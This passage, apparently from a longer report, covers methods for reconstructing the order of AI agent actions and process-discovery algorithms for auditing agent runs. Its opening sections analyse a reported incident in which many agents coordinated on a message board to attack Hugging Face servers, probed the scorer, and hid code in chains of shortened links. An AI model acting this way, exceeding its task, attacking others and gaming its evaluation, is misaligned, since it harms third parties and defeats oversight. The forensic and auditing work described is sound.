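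### How far apart two acts must be

If each of two estimated times may be a minute off, only a gap of more than two minutes settles which act came first. This is the tolerance rule from the previous section, with Δ set to two minutes. A stricter auditor can allow for larger errors and demand a wider gap:

| Error allowed for each time | Gap needed | Estimates within this error | Pairs with both within it |
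|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 24 seconds | 50% | 25% |
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 90% | 81% |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The last column assumes that the two errors are independent, and the percentages come from the well-covered stretches of the transcripts. A pair that falls outside the limits may still be in the right order, since both errors may be in the same direction. A ten-minute gap is a much safer basis for a finding than a two-minute one. In a stretch without known times, even an hour may not be enough.

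One agent posted a high-stakes proposal on the board and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. The estimated times are too coarse to show whether another agent reacted in that time. But the proposing agent's transcript shows that it had seen no veto when it went ahead, and this finding doesn't depend on the estimated times.

A long gap between two acts does not prove that the first influenced the second. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a directory on the board to serve as its personal mailbox, and announced it. About five hours later, a second agent did much the same. It could have seen the announcement, but in its reasoning it described the board as cluttered and thought it might introduce a new convention. Wijk and colleagues believe that it had the idea independently. The evidence of influence is far stronger in a later case, where an agent inspected another's mailbox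 only about seven minutes after its creation and explicitly copied the pattern.

A missing link does not prove that two agents acted independently, either. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on the package server, but agents also exchanged files through outside services.

### Reconstructions from outside OpenAI

Hugging Face had to work without the transcripts, and at first without knowing whose agents had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes running AI analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events and rebuilding the timeline in hours rather than days. Commercial models had refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines.

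A technical timeline, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the timeline's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, averaging just under three actions each. The actions came from logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved these logs while fighting off the intrusion, then compared them with its own server logs.

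This record had the clock times that the transcripts lacked, but the summary presents the attacker as a single agent. An auditor who took the log for the work of one agent would conclude that every action could have influenced all the later ones, and could mistake the parallel work of hundreds of agents for one continuous plan. The transcripts can correct this because they show which agent did what. The log could also improve the estimated times, because any command that appears in both records would give the transcript another known time. Wijk and colleagues do not list this among their sources.

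Exact times matter more when events happen faster. noze's summary of the timeline, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), counts 7,677 actions on 11 July, an average of 5.3 per minute. If each recorded time could have been up to a minute early or late, an auditor could not have determined whether a typical action came before or after about 21 others.

Hugging Face also published an animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), which divides 17,613 actions into nine phases and marks when each phase first and last occurred. Under the interval rule, overlapping phases have no order relative to each other, even if every action in them has an exact time.

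Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (September 2026), a third reconstruction, used only public evidence. The researchers collected web links that the agents had created with a link-shortening service. Each link contained a fragment of code and the identifier of the next link. By following these chains, the researchers reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code without needing timestamps to order the fragments. The chains give the order in which to read the fragments, which may differ from the order in which the agents created them. If the service assigned identifiers when it created links, an agent had to create the next link before it could mention it, so it must have built each chain starting from the last link. The chains do not show when an agent ran the finished code, or whether it ran it at all.

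### Which findings depended on exact order

By the reported times, the main stages of the attack were hours apart. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents could read files on a Hugging Face server from about 04:40 UTC on 11 July and run code there from about 16:00. noze puts full control of one machine at 19:53 and administrator rights across several clusters at 22:43. The smallest of these gaps is almost three hours. The first two stages are more than eleven hours apart, so even a nine-hour error in one of their times, the worst in the tests, would not reverse them. OpenAI's technical report gives them in the same order.

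Many other findings did not depend on the order of different agents' acts. An investigator can count the agents on the board without knowing which arrived first, and can show that an agent knew the attack was outside its task by reading that agent's reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had an analysis agent classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on 11 July, and it found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them. Timing errors of a minute could only have changed which agents fell just inside or outside that hour.

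Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues infer that something external probably ended their runs. This inference requires the runs to have ended close together, in any order. It is weakened because an unknown share of the transcripts are cut off early, so a transcript may end before its run does. However, activity on the board fell at the same time, which makes it more likely that the agents really had stopped.

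Exact order did matter for a group of messages about the scorer. Some agents left scripts that would post to the board when the scorer read a certain file. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer, so any message sent before then was a false alarm, often triggered by the agent's own testing. Wijk and colleagues found 351 candidate messages but could not tell from the wording which were sent after submission. They expect that most were false alarms. Exact times for the submissions and the messages would have shown which messages were sent too early.

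Tracing the chains of command required links between messages, because many messages on a busy board precede any given act without causing it, so timestamps alone were not enough. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received an assignment that led back to this coordinator. The links do not establish how much responsibility the coordinator bears for what those agents did.

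Wijk and colleagues and Hugging Face each set out to reconstruct a single event, and neither reports using process discovery to learn a usual order of steps from many runs. The transcripts might have allowed it, since more than a thousand agents passed through similar stages: finding the board, posting on it and, in most cases, joining the attack. But a model built from those runs would describe how agents came to take part in the attack. To learn what the agents normally did, an auditor would need runs in which nothing went wrong.

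## Inferring parallel steps from many sequential runs

Of the ten good runs of the table job, six logged the steps in the order L B V D N (list, back up, verify, drop, notify) and four in the order L V B D N. If two activities appear next to each other in both orders, neither seems to depend on the other, so the process discovery algorithm treats them as concurrent. If they appear next to each other in only one order, it treats the later one as dependent on the earlier one.

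The work starts with a count of how often each activity comes directly after each other one:

| | then B | then V | then D | then N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| V | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Almost all process mining tools can draw these counts as a graph, with an arrow for every count above zero. This graph is too permissive as a model of the job. The arrows from B to V and from V to B form a loop, so a path can repeat these steps any number of times. A path can also skip a step, as in L B D N, where the agent drops the table without checking whether anything uses it. Van der Aalst therefore treats the graph as a baseline and builds on it with algorithms that can represent concurrency.

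### The alpha algorithm

The alpha algorithm was the first to discover models with concurrency from event logs. It ignores the size of the counts and sorts each pair of activities by which counts are above zero:

- *x* → *y*: *y* sometimes comes directly after *x*, but *x* never comes directly after *y*.
- *x* ∥ *y*: each sometimes comes directly after the other.
- *x* # *y*: neither ever comes directly after the other.

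The ten runs give L → B, L → V, B → D, V → D, D → N and B ∥ V. The other four pairs, such as L and N, are marked #, which means only that neither step came immediately after the other in any of the runs.

The algorithm uses these relations to build a Petri net, a diagram in which boxes represent activities and tokens sit in circles called places. An activity can occur when every place that leads into it holds a token. It then removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place it leads to. Places therefore constrain when activities can occur, and the algorithm must determine which places to include.

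It looks for pairs of sets (*A*₁, *A*₂) in which every member of *A*₁ has the relation → to every member of *A*₂, while the members within each set all have the relation # to one another. It discards any pair that fits inside a larger one and draws a place for each pair that is left. For the table job these are:

- ({L}, {B}) and ({L}, {V})
- ({B}, {D}) and ({V}, {D})
- ({D}, {N})

(Similar places mark the start and end of the run.) The larger pair ({L}, {B, V}) does not qualify, because B ∥ V. In the finished net, L puts one token in front of B and another in front of V, so B and V can occur in either order. D needs a token from each. The net allows only L B V D N and L V B D N, as the job's rule requires.

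If every run had contained either B or V but never both, the relation between them would have been B # V. The pair ({L}, {B, V}) would then have qualified, and L would have produced a single token that either B or V could consume, but not both. The model would therefore have shown a choice between them.

### The Inductive Miner

The Inductive Miner works from the top down. It looks for a way to cut the activities into groups, splits the log accordingly, and repeats this on each piece until every piece holds one activity. It tries four kinds of cut, in this order:

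- An *exclusive choice* cut fits if no arrows connect the groups.
- A *sequence* cut fits if paths lead from earlier groups to later ones but never back.
- A *parallel* cut fits if every activity in each group sometimes comes directly after every activity in the others, and each group can both start and end the piece.
- A *redo loop* cut fits if one group does the work and the others lead from its end back to its start.

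The arrows from the ten runs connect all the steps, which rules out a choice cut. A sequence cut works and gives the groups {L}, {B, V}, {D} and {N}. Only the second group needs another cut. There, B comes before V in six runs and after it in four, so paths lead both ways and a sequence cut fails. A parallel cut works and gives the process tree →(L, ∧(B, V), D, N), where → stands for a sequence and ∧ for concurrency. This tree allows the same two lists as the Petri net.

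Van der Aalst also applies the algorithm to a hospital log of 1,856 patients. The resulting tree starts with an initial examination and ends with a final one. Between them, lab tests, a scan (X-ray or CT) and checkups are concurrent, and a checkup can lead to medicine and another checkup.

The basic Inductive Miner guarantees that its model allows every trace in the log used to build it. An auditor should therefore leave the incident run out of that log, because otherwise the model will accept the run and a later comparison will find nothing wrong. When no cut fits a piece of the log, the algorithm can fall back on a model that allows the activities in that piece in any order and any number of times. A run can't deviate from that part of the model, so finding no deviations there isn't evidence that the run was normal.

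### Frequency tests

Neither algorithm, in its basic form, distinguishes a pair of steps whose order is split six to four from a pair split 999 to one. A single logging error can therefore make dependent steps look concurrent. *Local Concurrency Detection in Business Process Event Logs* (Armas Cervantes, Dumas and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar effect in a log of 2,259 insurance claims. Two review steps usually occurred in one order and rarely in the other. The both-orders test counted them as concurrent in one part of the log but not in the next, and a change-detection program reported a process change between the two parts.

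Some algorithms therefore compare the counts. The Heuristics Miner calculates a dependency score. Writing |*x* > *y*| for the number of times *y* came directly after *x*, the score is

(|*x* > *y*| − |*y* > *x*|) / (|*x* > *y*| + |*y* > *x*| + 1)

A score near 1 means that *y* depends on *x*, and a score near 0 means that neither order dominates. For B and V it is (6 − 4) / (6 + 4 + 1) = 0.18, so the miner draws no arrow between them. The 1 in the denominator lowers scores based on few observations. L never came directly after B, yet the score from L to B is only 6/7, or 0.86, which would fall below a threshold of 0.9. The miner can be set to keep the strongest arrow into and out of each activity even if it falls below the threshold, and here that setting keeps every arrow the model needs.

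The miner uses a second score to determine whether L leads to both B and V or to only one of them. The score is the number of times B and V appeared next to each other, divided by the number of times either came directly after L, again adding 1 to the denominator. Here it is (6 + 4) / (6 + 4 + 1) = 0.91. It would be 0 if B and V were alternatives, so the miner treats them as concurrent.

The Split Miner uses a measure of imbalance. Provided that both orders occur and the two activities don't form a short loop, it treats them as concurrent if

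| |*x* > *y*| − |*y* > *x*| | / (|*x* > *y*| + |*y* > *x*|) < *ε*

The imbalance between B and V is 2/10 = 0.2. If the analyst sets *ε* to 0.3, the miner treats them as concurrent. If *ε* is 0.1, the miner drops the rarer arrow, from V to B, and the model shows V running only after the backup.

*Generalization in Automated Process Discovery* (Reißner, Armas-Cervantes and La Rosa, 2022) instead filters the arrows before applying the both-orders test. The filter keeps an arrow from *x* to *y* only if it occurs more often than a chosen fraction of the average of two totals, the occurrences of all arrows leaving *x* and of all arrows entering *y*. For the arrows between B and V, both totals are 10. With a fraction of 0.3, an arrow needs more than three occurrences, and the filter keeps both. With 0.5, it needs more than five, and the filter removes the arrow from V to B.

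The same ten runs therefore support either model, depending on a threshold that the data do not supply. Seeing both orders about equally often is also a doubtful sign of concurrency. Armas Cervantes and colleagues criticise an earlier statistical method for assuming that concurrent activities occur in all orders equally often. An AI model may tend to request the backup first. If it did so in 97 of 100 runs, the Split Miner's imbalance would be 0.94 and almost any threshold would produce a dependency. Yet the other three runs, if good and correctly logged, would be enough to prove that verification does not need the backup. An auditor can read those three runs to check for logging errors.

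### Concurrency oracles and false concurrency

A *concurrency oracle* is a procedure for identifying concurrent activities from an event log. Reißner and colleagues define it as two functions. One gives each pair of activities a 1 if they are concurrent and a 0 if not. The other uses these values to turn every trace into a partial order. The alpha oracle, which is the both-orders test on its own, gives a 1 only to B and V. It turns both lists from the ten runs into the same partial order, in which L precedes B and V, both precede D, and D precedes N. In *Inferring Activity Concurrency Relations from Incomplete Event Logs*, Barrón-Rubio and López-Mellado mention other ways to identify concurrency, such as asking a human expert or, where the log has start and end times, checking which activities overlapped.

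Loops make the alpha oracle report false concurrency. If a coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, edits again and tests again, each step directly follows the other, so the oracle marks the two as concurrent from a single run, although each test depends on the edit before it. Agents retry so often that this error could affect much of a log. Barrón-Rubio and López-Mellado compared oracles on logs generated from eight artificial models, and every false pair from the alpha oracle came from a short loop. The alpha+ oracle rejects any pair that occurs somewhere as *x y x*, which removes the edit-test pair. It does not remove the pair *a*, *b* in a trace such as *a b c d b a*, where the two orders are far apart.

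The order of two steps can also depend on the case. Armas Cervantes and colleagues describe the registration of land plans in two Australian states. Each state has a fixed order for "Update register" and "Update DCDB" (a second set of land records), but the order differs between the states. An oracle applied to both states together finds both orders and wrongly labels the updates concurrent.

This is a *global* oracle, because it applies one value to a pair of activities throughout the log. Armas Cervantes and colleagues propose a *local* oracle, under which two activities can be concurrent at some points of the process and not at others. Their method builds a graph of states, each defined by the set of steps that have occurred so far. In the table job, two routes lead from the state {L} to the state {L, B, V}, one with B first and one with V first. The routes form a diamond, and B and V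 are concurrent only between its two ends. The method joins two routes only if the same steps have occurred on both, and either those steps occurred in the same order or everything that follows is the same. No diamond forms if each order always leads to a different continuation.

In a test on logs generated from 82 artificial models, each with 10 to 20 nodes, the local oracle did better than the global one:

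| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the reported concurrency that was real | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| F-score: precision combined with the share of real concurrency found | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The advantage is probably somewhat smaller in practice, because Armas Cervantes and colleagues chose the local oracle's thresholds on the same 82 models.

They also applied both oracles to seven real logs. The local oracle classified between 25% and 100% of the global oracle's concurrent pairs as concurrent only in parts of the process or not at all. Nobody knew the correct answer for these logs, so the percentages measure only how much the oracles disagreed, and some of the disagreement may come from orders that the logs did not contain. But the global oracle did make clear mistakes. In a log of more than 150,000 Italian traffic fines, it labelled payment concurrent with every other step, including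 sending out the fine.

A local oracle can still tell two contexts apart only if they differ within the trace. Suppose the agent must verify before it backs up a production database, but backs up first on test databases. If the log doesn't record which database was involved, the two kinds of run form the same diamond as before, and the auditor would overlook a production run in which the agent backed up first. Dividing the runs by database, model version and harness version before discovery prevents this, as long as each group is large enough.

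### How many runs are enough

The alpha algorithm requires a *complete* log, meaning one that contains every pair of direct neighbours that the process can produce. Barrón-Rubio and López-Mellado define the *rate of completeness* as the share of these pairs that the log contains. The table job can produce seven pairs: L B, L V, B V, V B, B D, V D and D N. The six runs that read L B V D N contain only four of these pairs, a rate of 57%, and the other four runs supply the remaining three.

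Completeness asks for much less than seeing every possible order. Ten concurrent steps have 10!, or 3,628,800, orders but only 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of neighbours. One run shows nine of these pairs, so at least ten runs are necessary. Ten are enough only if no pair ever repeats. If every order is equally likely, a given ordered pair appears in a tenth of all runs, and the 45 pairs of steps divide on average as follows:

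| Runs | Neighbours in both orders | Neighbours in one order only | Never neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.5 | 21.7 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 41.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 44.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

After ten runs the alpha algorithm would therefore report about 22 dependencies among steps that have none.

An algorithm can extract more information from each run if it compares the order of all steps, not just neighbouring ones. Barrón-Rubio and López-Mellado do this with an older method by Agrawal and colleagues. They first isolate the steps that belong to the same loop and cut each trace wherever a step would repeat. They then treat two steps as concurrent if their order varies between the pieces. The method also uses indirect evidence, treating *c*, *d* and *e* as concurrent if *c* comes before *d* in one piece, *d* before *e* in another and *e* before *c* in a third. On logs with completeness rates of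 about 30% to 50%, it found considerably more of the real concurrency than the alpha oracle. For most of the eight models, over 90% of the pairs it reported were correct, but for one model almost 30% were false.

Even with only two parallel steps, a small sample may show just one order. If both orders are equally likely, the chance that five runs all show the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%. If the rarer order occurs in only 10% of runs, that chance rises to 59%. It then takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer order.

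More runs do not help if the way they are recorded fixes the order of the steps. Folz-Weinstein, Rennert and colleagues (2025), in *eST² Miner*, give an example from a German university. In a log of students' courses sorted by exam date, Technical Chemistry always follows Spectroscopy. Students take both in the same semester, but the Technical Chemistry exam is held later. A discovery algorithm would report a dependency between the courses, and adding more students would make that dependency look better supported.

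Agent logs have the same weakness. Some harnesses log a turn's calls in the order the model requested them. LangGraph did this in Khan's experiment even when the steps took effect in a different order. If the model always requests the backup before the verification, every run is logged as L B V D N. The alpha algorithm then returns a strict chain in which V depends on B, and a later run with V before B looks like a violation. An auditor should find out how the harness orders its entries before trusting any dependency between calls in the same turn.

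Equal timestamps are another source of error. According to Folz-Weinstein and colleagues, 87% of the events in a public log from the 2011 BPI Challenge have the same timestamp as the previous event. A sorting program that always breaks ties the same way creates false dependencies, while breaking them at random can make dependent steps look concurrent.

### The Mystery Machine

Facebook used similar reasoning to find out why its pages loaded slowly. One page request can set off work in hundreds of components on many computers, and no engineer knew all the dependencies among them. *The Mystery Machine* (Chow, Meisner and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that inferred the dependencies from logs the components already wrote. Each log entry needed only a request identifier, the computer's name, a local timestamp, and the names of the event and its task. To correct the clocks, the system assumed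 that a message and its reply take equally long, and used the exchange with the shortest round trip.

The system divides each request into segments, the intervals between two consecutive log entries of the same task. It starts by assuming every possible relationship between segments and drops each one that a request contradicts. "A happens before B" survives only if B never starts until A has ended. "A and B exclude each other" survives if they never overlap, in whichever order they come. (A third relationship covers queues, where one task handles items in the order in which another produced them.)

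For the table job, the method starts with 20 "happens before" relationships, one for each ordered pair of the five steps. If every step in the ten runs had ended before the next began, a run that reads L B V D N would eliminate the ten that contradict this order, including "V happens before B". The first run with V before B would eliminate "B happens before V". The remaining nine are exactly those the job requires.

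The alpha algorithm and the Mystery Machine both infer a dependency between two steps when no run contains a counterexample, so both report too many dependencies when they have too few runs. The Mystery Machine's initial analysis at Facebook covered over 1.3 million requests from 30 days, and Chow and colleagues found that the model needed hundreds of thousands of requests to settle. They relied on natural variation in timing to provide counterexamples, for instance when a user with fewer friends needed less work from the server. An auditor with ten runs from a harness that always starts calls in the same order has far less variation to work with.

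Chow and colleagues checked only part of the model. They concentrated on two components, for which the model contained 2,583 and 10,458 relationships, and confirmed specific relationships by reading source code, adding automatic checks and asking the engineers responsible. They give no error rate. They note that the model overstates concurrency when a component logs nothing for part of its work, since the missing segment may connect two others. By 2017 Facebook had replaced the system with Canopy, which handled 1.3 billion traces a day according to *Canopy* (2017), a summary of the paper that introduced it.

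The Mystery Machine distinguishes exclusion from concurrency, which is useful to an auditor. Two calls that each rewrite the same file may be safe to run in either order but not at the same time. If the calls appear in both orders across sequential runs, the alpha algorithm labels them concurrent, but that label is not evidence that they were safe to run at the same time.

### From usual behaviour to the incident run

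A discovered model describes what runs usually do, but it cannot show what happened in one particular run. In the table job, for example, the incident run's log, ordered by start time, is L B V D N. Both the Petri net and the process tree accept this sequence because six of the ten good runs have the same one.

The alpha oracle errs further if an auditor uses it to turn the incident log into a partial order. It keeps B and D in log order because their value is 0, so the partial order puts the backup before the drop. The server's records show that the backup ended 31 seconds after the drop finished. The oracle also relaxes the order of B and V. They did overlap in this run, but the oracle would have produced the same partial order if they had run an hour apart, because its output depends on the other runs and the order of the list, and neither contains the times of these two steps.

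Adding the server's times to the log does not solve the problem if the auditor uses the incident as another run from which to infer the model. The Mystery Machine's method would find that B had not ended when D and N started, and would drop "B happens before D" and "B happens before N". An oracle that looks for overlapping times would label B and D concurrent. Either way, the model would lose the dependency that the incident violated. Both methods treat whatever happened as allowed, which is reasonable for finding delays in web pages but not for auditing an incident.

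Earlier runs are weak evidence about the incident run, even when they are fully recorded. If start and end times proved that the backup had finished before the drop in all ten earlier runs, a violation rate of 26% would still produce ten clean runs in a row about 5% of the time. The auditor is also examining the incident run because something went wrong, so it is more likely than other runs to have departed from the usual order.

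Usual behavior is also not necessarily permitted. Van der Aalst points out that an event log records only what happened and doesn't show what must not happen. If the agent had often dropped tables before their backups were complete, and had been lucky each time, the discovered model would include that order as normal behavior. The rule that the backup must finish first has to come from the job's instructions or from knowledge of how databases work.

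The ten runs can still help an auditor decide where to look. If the incident log had read L B D V N, it would not have fit the model, because D never came before V in those runs. The auditor could then have checked the turns and timestamps of those two calls to see whether the agent really dropped the table before verifying that nothing used it.

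## Process discovery from partially ordered runs

If a harness records when each step starts and ends, every run comes with a partial order, and a single run can show that two steps overlapped. The algorithms in the previous section cannot use this information because they accept only lists, so an auditor has to flatten each run into a list before applying them.

Picking one list per run discards the overlaps and can create the false dependencies described earlier. Writing out every linearisation preserves the overlaps but distorts the counts. Suppose server records show that in each of the ten good runs of the table job, the backup (B) and the verification (V) overlapped, and both ended before the drop (D) began. Each good run then has two linearisations, and the incident run has four. The incident therefore supplies 4 of the 24 lists, or 17%, although it is only one run in eleven. A run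 with ten parallel steps would supply about 3.6 million lists, far more than all the other runs combined. Sampling a few linearisations at random keeps the log small, but the result depends on the sample.

In August 2026 Kourani and colleagues published a version of the Inductive Miner that reads partially ordered traces directly. It searches for cuts as before, but it changes how the evidence is counted and how the runs are divided after a cut.

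### Counting unordered pairs in both directions

The ordinary miner counts how often one activity comes directly after another in a list. For a log *L* of partially ordered traces *π*, the new count is

DFG(*a*, *b*) = Σ *L*(*π*) × (cov(*a*, *b*) + inc(*a*, *b*))

Here *L*(*π*) is the number of runs with the trace *π*, and cov(*a*, *b*) is the number of times *a* precedes *b* in that trace with no third step between them in the partial order. Similarly, inc(*a*, *b*) is the number of times *a* and *b* are unordered. Since inc(*a*, *b*) equals inc(*b*, *a*), each unordered pair adds one to the count in both directions.

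In the incident run, listing the tables (L) precedes everything, and V, D and the notification (N) follow one another. B is unordered with V, D and N. The counts are therefore:

| | then B | then V | then D | then N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| N | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The harness's list, L B V D N, gives only four of these ten counts and none from D or N back to B. The new rule also allows a run to have several first or last steps. Here L is the only first step, but B and N are both last steps because no step started after either had ended.

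Together, the four linearisations of the incident run contain the same ten pairs of neighbours that the rule finds. This holds for any run, because two steps can be neighbours in some linearisation exactly when one immediately precedes the other or the two are unordered. The rule therefore finds every pair that a full enumeration would, without listing any linearisations.

How to weight the counts is a choice, and it matters once an analyst filters out rare pairs. Averaging over the four lists would give 0.75 for L to V, V to D and D to N, and 0.25 for the other seven pairs. Kourani and colleagues instead give full weight to both directions of an unordered pair, because replacing the run with a single list could have given full weight to either one. They accept that other weightings can be justified.

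### Cuts, projection and recursion

One good run is now enough to discover the job's structure. Its counts give a sequence cut into {L}, {B, V}, {D} and {N}, and a parallel cut then separates B and V because they are unordered. The result is →(L, ∧(B, V), D, N), the same process tree that the sequential miner needed both lists to find.

The method gives →(L, ∧(B, →(V, D, N))) for the incident run alone. B has counts in both directions with each of the three later steps, so the miner places it parallel to all of them. This tree describes the run accurately, but as a norm it would permit dropping a table during its backup. Adding the incident to the ten good runs produces the same tree if the auditor filters nothing. The count from B to D is then 11, but the single count from D to B is enough to remove the dependency. As with the sequential miner, the auditor has to exclude the incident run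 from the log used for learning.

After each cut, the miner divides every run among the groups and repeats the process on the parts. For sequence and parallel cuts it uses *block projection*, which keeps all of a group's steps and any order among them, so the overlaps are preserved for the next round.

Choices and loops need more care, because a run can pass through the same group several times. Suppose a coding agent edits a file, tests it, asks for a review, then edits and tests again, and a cut puts editing and testing in one group. Block projection would merge the two rounds into one. *Visit projection* links two steps of the group if one immediately precedes the other in the whole run or if they are unordered, and treats each connected set as a separate visit. The review comes between the first test and the second edit, so those steps are not linked and the two rounds are correctly treated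 as separate visits.

This can fail when a job runs in the background. If the same group also contained a job that ran from the first edit to the last test, that job would be unordered with all four steps and would link them into one visit. Agents that leave servers or long builds running produce such runs.

The miner stops or falls back on a looser model in the same situations as the sequential version does. The two behave the same on fully ordered runs.

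### POWL models

The method produces models in the Partially Ordered Workflow Language (POWL). A POWL model can be a single activity, a silent step that does nothing, or smaller POWL models combined through a choice, a loop or a partial order.

POWL models can include partial orders, which process trees lack. *Discovering partially ordered workflow models* (Kourani, van Zelst and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online shop where the customer selects items, sets a payment method, pays and picks a free reward that depends on the total. The customer must select items and set a payment method before paying, but only has to select items before picking the reward. A POWL model can represent each of these dependencies separately, whereas a process tree must either repeat activities or allow orders that the shop forbids, such as paying before selecting anything.

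The table job would run into the same limit if the agent also had to file a usage report. D would wait for both B and V, but the report would wait only for V. A tree that contains each step once cannot express this, so the auditor's model would rule out at least one permitted order or allow at least one forbidden order.

The miner finds such a partial order by checking which activities come later in a run, whether directly or not. One group precedes another if each of its activities is at some point followed by every activity of the other group, and the reverse never happens. Two groups are concurrent if each activity in either group is at some point followed by every activity in the other. Kourani, van Zelst and colleagues also proved that every POWL model is *sound*, meaning that each step can occur, the end is always reachable, and no place in the corresponding Petri net ever holds two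 tokens. *Unlocking Non-Block-Structured Decisions* (Kourani, Park and van der Aalst, 2025) added "choice graphs", which represent choices much as partial orders represent concurrency. The 2026 method uses them for choices and loops. The software is available through PyPI's *POWL Miner* page as a Python library that reads event logs from CSV files and exports the models as diagrams.

### Speed, tie-breaking and sample size

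Kourani and colleagues tested the 2026 method in three experiments, none of which used agent logs. In the first, they built a single run with one opening step, *k* parallel steps and one closing step, and raised *k* from 2 to 10. At *k* = 10, writing out all 3,628,800 possible orderings took about 32 minutes, and mining them took another ten minutes. The direct method found the parallel block in 8 milliseconds. Mining one arbitrary ordering was just as fast but did not detect the concurrency.

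Full enumeration is a weak baseline, though, because random sampling needs far fewer lists. In a random list of ten parallel steps, the probability that one given step comes directly before another is one in ten. A hundred random lists would therefore contain all 90 ordered pairs more than 99% of the time. Mining them would be quick, since the 720 lists for *k* = 6 took under 0.2 seconds. The direct method's main advantage over sampling is that its result does not depend on which lists are drawn.

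The second experiment used the BPI Challenge 2012 log, which records loan applications at a Dutch financial institution. By Folz-Weinstein and colleagues' count, 5% of its events have the same timestamp as the event before. Kourani and colleagues kept only the events that mark the completion of a step, and made two sequential logs from them. One broke ties in ascending order of activity name and the other in descending order. For the direct method they left tied events unordered. They then checked all three models against both sequential logs, measuring the share of traces that fit and the *precision*, which is higher when a model allows little beyond what the log contains:

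| Ties in the mined log | Fit, ascending log | Fit, descending log | Precision, ascending log | Precision, descending log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending | 100% | 80.6% | 0.220 | 0.253 |
| Descending | 64.8% | 100% | 0.252 | 0.219 |
| Left unordered | 100% | 100% | 0.174 | 0.178 |

The two sequential logs contain the same events with the same times, but a model mined from one rejected up to 35% of the traces in the other. An auditor using such a model could report a deviation caused only by the alphabetical ordering of events.

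Avoiding this lowered precision by about a fifth compared with checking each sequential model against its own log. Kourani and colleagues argue that the extra orderings the model allows reflect uncertainty already present in the data. That is fair, but a looser model still catches fewer real deviations. All three models are loose, so fitting one of them is only weak evidence that a run is normal.

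Filtering out rare behaviour narrowed the differences. With a threshold of 0.8, every model fitted 26.2% of the traces in each log. The direct method's precision was 0.669 and 0.674, within the sequential models' range of 0.651 to 0.712. But a model that rejects almost three-quarters of ordinary traces would give an auditor too many false alarms.

The third experiment tested how many runs each kind of input needs. Kourani and colleagues treated a model with a lot of concurrency, mined earlier from the same loan log, as the true process. They simulated 1,000 runs and stored each as both a partial order and one random linearisation of that order. Then they mined models from the first *n* runs in each form and checked them against all 1,000 linearisations.

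With partial orders, nine runs were enough for every list to fit, and this held for all larger samples. With lists, it took about 24 runs, and the fit dipped around 27 and 28 before staying at 100% from 29 onwards. The researchers also scored how closely each model's behaviour matched the true process. With partial orders, the score reached about 0.68 after eight runs, 0.88 after 50 and 0.91 after 80. With lists, it reached 0.68 after about 24 runs and stayed there.

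The exact figures come from one reference model and one random sequence of runs, and a process with less concurrency would show a smaller gap. The simulation also used error-free partial orders, whereas an auditor has to extract them from imperfect records. On the other hand, it favored the lists by shuffling unordered steps at random, because some harnesses always log parallel calls in the same order.

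### Other ways to mine overlapping steps

Process discovery algorithms could use start and end times well before 2026. In *Using Life Cycle Information in Process Discovery*, Leemans, Fahland and van der Aalst adapted the Inductive Miner to logs that contain a start event and a completion event for each step. Their version treats two activities as concurrent only if they overlapped in some run. If the activities occur in both orders but never overlap, it can label them *interleaved*.

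Their example is an imaginary hospital where a patient needs an X-ray and an MRI scan while a laboratory examines a tissue sample. The patient cannot be in two machines at once, so the scans are interleaved, meaning they happen one at a time in either order, but the laboratory work can overlap with either scan. The miner recovered exactly this structure from two runs. The 2026 method would treat the two scans as concurrent, because one run in each order produces the same two-way counts as an overlap. The Mystery Machine makes a similar distinction between mutual exclusion and concurrency.

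The lifecycle-aware miner needs all starts and completions in one list, so somebody still has to guess the order of tied events. When a start has no matching completion, the preparation step inserts a completion immediately after it, so a backup with no recorded end would again seem to finish before the drop. The miner's models also cannot express a rule about starts alone, such as that monitoring must start before a deployment starts but may end later. A partial order over whole steps has the same limitation, which an auditor can remove by treating each step's start and end as separate steps.

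The 2025 method of Kourani, Park and van der Aalst merges the runs' partial orders into one. It keeps "*u* precedes *v*" if at least one run shows it and every run that contains both steps agrees. A run in which the two are unordered counts as disagreement, so adding the incident to the ten good runs would delete the arrow from B to D. The method separates out choices, loops and optional steps, and guarantees that the model allows every linearisation of every run it learned from. It does not filter out rare behaviour. When arrows conflict, it may remove different ones each time, so two auditors who share only the log can get different models.

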